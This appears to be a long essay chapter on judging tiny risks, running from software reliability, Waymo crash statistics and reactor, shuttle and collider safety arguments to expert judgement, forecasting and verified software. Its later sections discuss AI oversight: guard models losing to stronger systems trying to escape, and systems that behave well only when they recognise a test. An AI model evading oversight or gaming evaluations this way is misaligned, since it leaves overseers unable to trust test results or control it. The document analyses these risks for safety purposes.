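One proposal for making software more reliable was to have separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification and have the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

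John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places.

For highly reliable programs, no practical experiment could confirm that separately written versions fail independently. Suppose independence would make joint failures happen about once in 10 billion hours, but they actually happen once in 10 million. A team could test for 100 years and probably not see one. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to either accept much weaker reliability requirements or give up trying to confirm reliability by experiment. They added that experiments could not settle whether voting or formal verification was better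 for such systems, so the choice would have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident a reasonable person should be after a test with no failures. They calculated that if the tester starts with no idea how reliable the program is, and it runs for *t* hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another *t* hours before it fails. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester must therefore first run the program for a billion hours without failure, or start with strong reasons to think it reliable.

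Apart from testing, it is hard to find reasons to believe that a program is good enough. A company might point out that its method has produced a good enough program every time. If it has done so five times out of five, and there is no other evidence, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 chance of success next time, or about a 14% chance of failure. A proof would help more. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems.

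Aviation regulators responded by not requiring an estimate of the probability of software errors. The industry's guidelines for certifying airliner software explained that no available method of estimating it was trustworthy enough, and described good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this left certification to qualitative evaluation alone, although the aircraft still needed a very low failure rate. A later version, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, still offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as program structure, because the available methods are still not trustworthy enough.

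British nuclear regulators instead required less of the software. Their draft guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure can support that figure. A plant that needs better protection must get it from a separate safety system.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars illustrate this problem, because they have now travelled far enough to support some claims about their safety but not others. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles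 without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Other claims need very different distances:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Death rate 20% lower | 11 billion |
| Reported injury rate no higher, if nobody is hurt | 3.9 million |
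| Reported injury rate 20% lower | 161 million |

The distances for a 20% improvement assume that the cars are 20% safer and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Detecting an improvement in injury rates takes far fewer miles than detecting one in death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common.

By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's figures for five cities, they were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less common.

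Chance does not explain a gap of that size, and analysts outside the company have found one too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in only one of the four markets, Austin. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the kinds of roads where they operate.

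Waymo's driving record does not establish that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The cars have driven close to the 275 million miles needed to show a death rate below the national one, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's car was not to blame, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

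Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers, since they have fewer of the serious-injury crashes that are most likely to kill people. But this is an inference from serious-injury crashes to fatal ones. Waymo's detailed study of its first 56.7 million miles covered outcomes that were common enough for statistical tests at that distance, which included serious injuries but not deaths as a separate category.

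The record also provides little evidence about snow, a new version of the software, or a cyberattack that affects every car at once. Any of these could change the crash rate suddenly, and past crash rates predict future ones only if conditions stay similar. Some failures have little to do with how well the software drives. When the newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off.

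Kalra and Paddock had warned that nobody could drive enough test miles to show that self-driving cars were safe before the public used them. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, and it calls the figures "retrospective validation". It decides whether its cars are ready by using a safety case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone therefore had to judge that argument before Waymo had driven enough miles to check it. This was tolerable because a crash harms a few people and the company can then stop the fleet and fix the fault.

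### Estimates for reactors and space shuttles

Nuclear engineers cannot let reactors melt down to measure how often it happens, so they break an accident into steps. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the two happen together about once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in a melted core.

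The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed for the US government in 1975, estimated that a reactor would have about one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. Its summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites.

Much of this arithmetic depends on judgement. Analysts must identify every important branch, estimate how often operators make mistakes, and decide whether one event, such as a fire, could disable several safety systems at once. In the example above, if whatever burst the pipe also damaged the cooling system, the two failures would happen together as often as once in 1,000 years.

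In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of the Reactor Safety Study but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and it criticised the summary as a poor description of the study's contents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

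Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. One accident cannot refute an estimate of one in 20,000. The study had also drawn attention to small leaks and human error when regulators worried mainly about the largest pipes bursting. Its event trees were therefore more useful for finding a plant's weaknesses than for estimating how safe it was.

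When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986, it stated the main ones in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people living nearby. The risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC then set numerical objectives for applying these goals. For example, a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is one in 2 million per year. An analyst can estimate whether a plant meets that limit, but no calculation shows why a risk becomes significant at 0.1%.

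In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

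The shuttle's record could not have justified the managers' figure. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 8 on the chance of losing one on a given flight. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

Feynman also found that NASA officials misused the term "safety factor". Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. Tests showed that a ring failed only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. The erosion showed that NASA did not understand the joint, so nobody could predict how deep the next erosion would be.

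*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the *Challenger* launch decision with decisions about AI and argues that a lack of solid statistics is no reason to ignore a warning. The shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but people still have to derive them from experts' qualitative assessments, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use rough estimates. But when estimates within one organisation differ by a factor of 1,000, a single number can hide a disagreement about whose judgement to trust. Psychologists have also studied directly how well experts' probabilities match events.

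### When the safety argument may be wrong

Particle physicists faced the same problem with far smaller probabilities. In the late 1990s, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might produce a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into strange matter too. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If such collisions were dangerous, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. One influential paper used this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

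Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should conclude from a number like that. The calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, but the reader wants to know the probability of disaster. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

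P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^-9, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and disaster would still have only a one in 1,000 chance if the argument were flawed. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The risk is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The correction matters only when the estimate is very small. If the estimate were 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly change the result.

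Ord and colleagues thought that one in 1,000 was an optimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. An analysis of medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose for 1% to 2% of the drugs they administer, even though lives depend on it. The strange-matter argument had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

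"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had a sound theory but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was far too low because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which also produces heat. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed either of the last two mistakes.

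In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the collider argument ignored survivorship bias. They corrected for this with evidence about when planets form, and calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

Physicists made a stronger case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where critics feared that collisions would create a black hole. A 2008 safety paper argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, cosmic rays should already have produced similar black holes. Those would probably have been electrically charged, so the Earth and other bodies would have trapped them, yet these bodies have survived. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still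 see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because a disaster would require all three arguments to be wrong.

The benefit still depends on how independent the arguments are. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But physicists trained in the same theories wrote all three, and Knight and Leveson's programmers showed how easily people working separately can make the same mistake.

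Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report should not be the final assessment of the collider's risk. With 6.5 billion people alive, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require the probability of a disaster that killed everyone to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the report's safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

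Many physicists would reply that 0.15% is far too high. A flaw in one safety argument does not invalidate everything else people know about physics. When Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap they had found, for example, the risk they calculated was lower than the original limit. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion, the total in the earlier example stays at about one in a billion. The formula is correct, but its result depends mostly on P(X | not A), the quantity people know least about.

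Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They admitted that their argument might be flawed, but even a 90% chance of that would raise the estimate in their example only from 10^-9 to about 10^-7.

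The formula undermines extremely small probability estimates the most. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC paper, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure of any argument. The figure may be correct within the theory, but a judge deciding whether to stop the collider would learn almost nothing from the difference between 10^-20 and 10^-40.

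### Calculating the probability of losing control

In May 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system before building one. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their chances. He named this probability the "Compton constant", after the limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. He hoped that if several companies published figures, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules.

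He and three colleagues at MIT, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, had just shown what such a calculation might look like in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated supervision as a contest between a weaker AI system, which acts as the guard, and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They rated both with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the stronger side's score is *d* points higher, the weaker side's chance of winning is

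1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A guard that scores 400 points below its opponent in a game has a 1/11 chance of success, or about 9%. Tests in four games measured how these scores depended on the models' general ability. When general ability differed by 400 points, the guard's estimated chance of success ranged from about 9% in a war game to 52% in a debate. Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at about 90%.

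A company could not show by testing alone that the risk of a system escaping is below one in a million. It would need 3 million independent trials without a failure, in conditions where the system really could escape. Even that would not be enough if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. And if a single failure would be irreversible, nobody could safely run the trials that matter most.

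The calculation therefore has to rest on a model, and this one depends on judgements about how large the gap in ability will be, whether a debate or a war game is a better guide to real supervision, and whether a superintelligence would try to escape at all. Different answers could move the result from 90% to almost nothing. Writing the assumptions down lets critics identify which one they reject, which is difficult when a company only says that it is confident.

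The formula from the collider debate undermines very low estimates, but an estimate of 90% is much harder to dismiss. Someone who gave Tegmark's model only a 10% chance of being right would still have to accept a risk of at least 9%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* likewise rejects the complaint that worrying about AI means giving in to any sufficiently dreadful story, however improbable, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

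## Studies of expert judgement

Tegmark's estimate of 90% rests partly on judgements about things nobody can calculate, such as how far an AI system's abilities will exceed those of its guard. Psychologists have been checking expert judgements against later events since the mid-twentieth century. They have found that some experts are remarkably accurate, while others do no better than a short formula or an ordinary newspaper reader.

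### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple formulas predicted things such as students' results or whether someone would become violent. A typical formula takes a few facts about each person, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up. Statisticians choose the weights that would have worked best on past cases, then apply them to new ones. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

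*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas, most of them from psychology and medicine. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas did better in 63 of these studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

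Formulas can be more accurate than experts partly because people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality test results of psychiatric patients and asked them to say which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, even though he had derived it only from that clinician's judgements.

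Suppose a clinician's rating is a sensible weighting of the evidence plus a random error, due to tiredness or mood, with the same variance. If the weighting alone has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, where 1 would be perfect, then the rating has a correlation of 0.6 / √2, or about 0.42. A formula that copies the weighting leaves out the error, so its correlation is still 0.6.

People also read too much into striking details. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people guess that her university marks are about as exceptional as her early reading. Suppose her reading was two standard deviations above average (the top 2%) and early reading has a correlation of 0.3 with university marks. The best guess is then that her marks are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, which is only in the top 27%.

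Clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, whereas they had to decide about one patient. Meehl answered that someone forced to play Russian roulette only once would still care whether the revolver held one bullet or five. People sometimes make the same objection about advanced AI, saying it is too unusual for statistics. Meehl's answer works less well there because nobody knows the odds. A statistical formula needs a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and there is no record of superintelligent systems from which to work out the formula's weights.

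### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were excellent. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed.

Klein studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would unfold, and used it if they saw no problem. Researchers in his field also studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who could not at first explain how they knew. Interviewers went through particular cases with the nurses and identified the signs they were using, which other nurses could then learn. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature.

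As a young man in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as confident about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick babies provide such cues, but the stock market provides few, because traders have already acted on any public information that would predict share prices.

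In an earlier review that fits this pattern, James Shanteau found that livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and people who classify soils performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. He listed nurses and doctors in both groups because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Weather forecasters similarly predict rain better than hail.

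Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which made him more confident.

Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a 1973 study by Paul Slovic, people who predicted horse races professionally became more confident but no more accurate as they received more information about each race.

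### Seven engineers and an embankment

Engineers who build on soft ground know a lot about soil but rarely see an embankment collapse, because they design embankments to stay up. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT had an unusual chance to check these engineers' judgement. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, a 40-foot embankment had stood on 120 feet of soft clay since 1968, and in the summer of 1974 MIT and the Massachusetts public works department planned to load part of it until it failed.

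Mary-Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it give way. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it, though three or four should have if the engineers had judged their own uncertainty well.

If the seven predictions had been independent, well-calibrated engineers would have had a (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128, chance of all missing. But all seven predictions concerned one embankment, and the engineers relied on much the same theory and soil data. One shared mistake could have made all seven miss, so this is weaker evidence than seven misses on seven different embankments. The calculation uses the usual account, in which the ranges were 50% bounds. The engineer Gregory Baecher's slides in Texas A&M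 University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021) reproduce the results but label the ranges as 95% bounds, which would make the result far worse.

*The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) reports that groups of experts tend to estimate averages well but give ranges that are too narrow. This matters because designers base safety margins on how wrong they think they could be.

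### Judging the risk from AI

AI researchers meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for some of their judgements, and can develop real skill in making them. A researcher who trains models every week soon finds out whether a change made the models better at writing code, and one who attacks safety filters learns within minutes whether an attack worked.

Neither gets any feedback on whether a system much more capable than people would try to take control, because nobody has built one. Their skill at shorter tasks may still make them confident about this question. Kahneman thought professionals often become overconfident by applying what they know to problems on which they have had little useful feedback.

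The feedback they do get could resemble the typhoid doctor's. If a system behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, every clean result gives the testers unwarranted confidence. The same doubts apply to people who feel certain that advanced AI will be fatal, since they have had no more practice than anyone else.

These conditions apply to intuition but not to every kind of reasoning. LA-602 was written by physicists who had never seen the atmosphere catch fire, but other people could check its premises and arithmetic. An explicit argument about AI can be good without a track record if its premises are better supported than its author's sense that the conclusion is right.

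### What improves judgement

One simple improvement is to replace vague words with numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Engineers still disagree about how far to quantify their judgement. Baecher considers it poor practice to leave engineering judgement unquantified. Norbert Morgenstern, another specialist in soil engineering, worries more about what calculations omit, such as an undetected thin layer of clay or a contractor who ignores the design. He recommends a structured qualitative analysis of what could go wrong and what would follow, though he does not rule out calculations. Numbers make it easier to compare people's estimates, but they do not reveal a hazard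 that everyone has overlooked.

Numbers can also show when a reassuring result should reassure people only a little. In one of Christian's examples, an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a site contains a layer of soil that would turn to liquid in an earthquake. A borehole has a 30% chance of detecting the layer if it exists, and a 5% chance of seeming to detect it if it does not. After three boreholes find nothing, the probability that the layer exists is

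0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.95³) ≈ 0.29

It has fallen from 50% to only 29%. The same would be true of an AI system that passed three independent tests, each with these chances of detecting dangerous behaviour or raising a false alarm.

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method for deciding how much to rely on each expert. An analyst mixes the questions that matter with test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated expert should miss about 2 of 20 test answers. An expert who misses 12 has given ranges that are far too narrow, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many less than once in 10 million such tests. Cooke's method gives this expert almost no weight. It gives the most weight to experts who are well calibrated and also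 give narrow ranges, because anyone can avoid misses by making every range very wide.

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 17 years of applications of expert judgement. In a later application, *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, experts assessed dikes along the Rhine because engineers often suspected that the official method overestimated some of the chances of failure. One approach was to ask them what flow of water would cause at least one dike to fail, since people who know rivers can picture a flow much better than a probability of one in 10,000. Baecher similarly advises never asking experts directly for the probability of a rare event, but having them estimate the inputs to a model.

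Philip Tetlock collected long-range political and economic forecasts from experts for about 15 years, and by 2005 it was clear that the experts were no more accurate than untrained people who read newspapers. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, whom Tetlock called "foxes", were more accurate than those with one grand theory, whom he called "hedgehogs".

From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political events, usually less than a year ahead. The organisers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Short training in probability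 and working in teams both made the volunteers more accurate. The best 2% became known as superforecasters, and most of them stayed well ahead in later years.

This kind of scoring is of little use for rare disasters, for the same reason that one safe test at Trinity gave little evidence about the risk to the atmosphere. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, it would take more than 20 uneventful years for the record to favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1.

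### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and to persuade one another. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged over months of argument. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

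By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. It hoped to find out whether people who were right about the near future also agreed about the distant one. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| What AI systems achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
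|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts of AI progress were less wrong than the superforecasters', but that may not be a good reason to trust their higher estimates of the risk from AI. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more wrong. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts simply expect their own field to advance quickly, and the AI experts were less wrong because AI did advance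 quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

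The institute found no significant correlation between how accurate participants had been and how much risk they saw by 2100. This makes it very hard to use Cooke's method to settle the argument about AI. The method relies on experts who do well on test questions also doing well on the question that matters, and the tournament results don't show which side that would favour. However, the finding is based on only thirty-eight questions over three years, and the next large group of answers is not due until 2030.

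More frequent forecasts may improve expert judgement. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly once a month. That should give them the regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary, at least on questions about the near future.

### One long argument or many rough ones

The foxes' success suggests a way to reason when no single argument is reliable. Karnofsky called it cluster thinking and defended it in a 2014 essay, *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions from each. No single perspective can outweigh all the others, however high the stakes it implies, because it might contain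 an unnoticed mistake.

If a company is deciding whether to release an AI system, a sequence thinker might estimate the chance that the system is dangerous, the harm it could do and the benefits of releasing it, then compare the totals. A cluster thinker would also ask what happened with similar systems, what outside critics believe, and whether the people who favour release stand to profit from it.

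A long argument can be unlikely to hold even when each of its premises is probably true. Yudkowsky's case against the smile-seeking AI had five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The conclusion is therefore uncertain, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because a 33% chance of disaster would be intolerable and the disaster could also come about in ways the argument does not mention.

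Combining several rough estimates reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. The average of nine equally rough estimates with independent errors has a typical error one-third as large as that of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls by only about a quarter. Nine considerations from the same group of friends may share many of the same errors, and so be worth little more than one.

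The main objection to cluster thinking is that it protects bias from criticism. If people don't state how much each consideration counts, they can give more weight to those that favour what they already want, perhaps without realising it. One false step is enough to refute a long chain of argument, but if a critic refutes one of nine separate considerations, defenders can still point to the other eight. Karnofsky accepted that sequence thinking is easier to follow and criticise. He recommended it for discussion and for finding new ideas, but preferred cluster thinking for the final decision.

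Limiting the influence of every argument is also a problem when one of them is right. Before Castle Bravo, a physicist who worked out what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 would have had one argument against the judgement of a whole laboratory, and that argument should have outweighed it. Unprecedented dangers are especially likely to be given too little weight this way, because most of the other perspectives come from experience of ordinary conditions.

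Meehl's clinicians were cluster thinkers, who considered everything they knew about a patient and formed an overall view. The formulas that beat them also combined several considerations, but with the same weights every time. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later found that even formulas that gave every consideration equal weight often did better than experts. People therefore go wrong when they weigh the factors afresh in each case, not when they consider many factors. A group deciding whether an AI system is safe, or reviewing somebody else's safety case, could likewise write down its considerations and their weights before it sees the results.

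Klein's "premortem" can make the list of considerations more complete. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed disastrously. Each spends two minutes writing down why, and then they read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. This gives members who had kept quiet about a doubt a reason to mention it, though the team must still decide how much that doubt should count.

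## The record of formally verified software

Whether a proof deserves more trust than experienced judgement is partly a factual question, because engineers have deployed verified software and others have tried to break it. Computer scientists argued about the question long before this record existed.

### A quarrel over proofs nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues have looked for errors in its proof, simplified it, taught it and used the result in their own work. Nobody would do this for a program proof, they argued, because it is long and dull and goes out of date whenever the program changes. They saw little reason why a programmer would believe an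 automatic verifier if it took a 300-line specification and, some hours later, produced a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but that a program running on a machine is a physical process, and people can learn what it will do only by observing it. He concluded that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote to the journal to condemn the article as ill-informed and irresponsible. Fetzer's main point is now uncontroversial, and seL4's developers accept it.

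By the 1990s people relied on a great deal of software, and almost none of it had been proved correct. Tony Hoare, who had devised one of the standard methods for proving programs correct, had expected unreliable programs to cause much more trouble than they did. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to computers, in which software errors explained only about ten, most of them from wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment. Hoare credited well-managed design, code reviews, heavy testing, and programs that check their own data and recover from mistakes.

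His figures covered accidents. Ordinary users find bugs by chance, and programmers fix the ones users find most often. An attacker searches for bugs nobody has found, so a low number of accidents is much weaker evidence of safety for software that attackers can reach.

### Systems that came with a proof

An operating-system kernel controls programs' access to a computer's memory and devices. The seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the length of the proof as 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the kernel, reported in 2009 that testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code and that verification had found another 144.

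The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which started in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a team of professional hackers could easily take over its computers. Engineers then rebuilt the software on top of seL4, which kept the software's parts separate. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks to try again, starting with control of one part of the system, which the engineers had given them. They could crash that part but could not use it to disrupt the rest. In a later trial they attacked while the helicopter was in the air, and it kept flying normally.

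The same kind of team had broken in easily before the change, so the new design clearly made break-ins much harder, though six weeks without one doesn't prove that none is possible. Most of the helicopter's software still had no proof, but the verified kernel confined whatever went wrong elsewhere. A developer who verified the software around an AI model, but not the model, would likewise be relying on the verified part to confine the model's failures.

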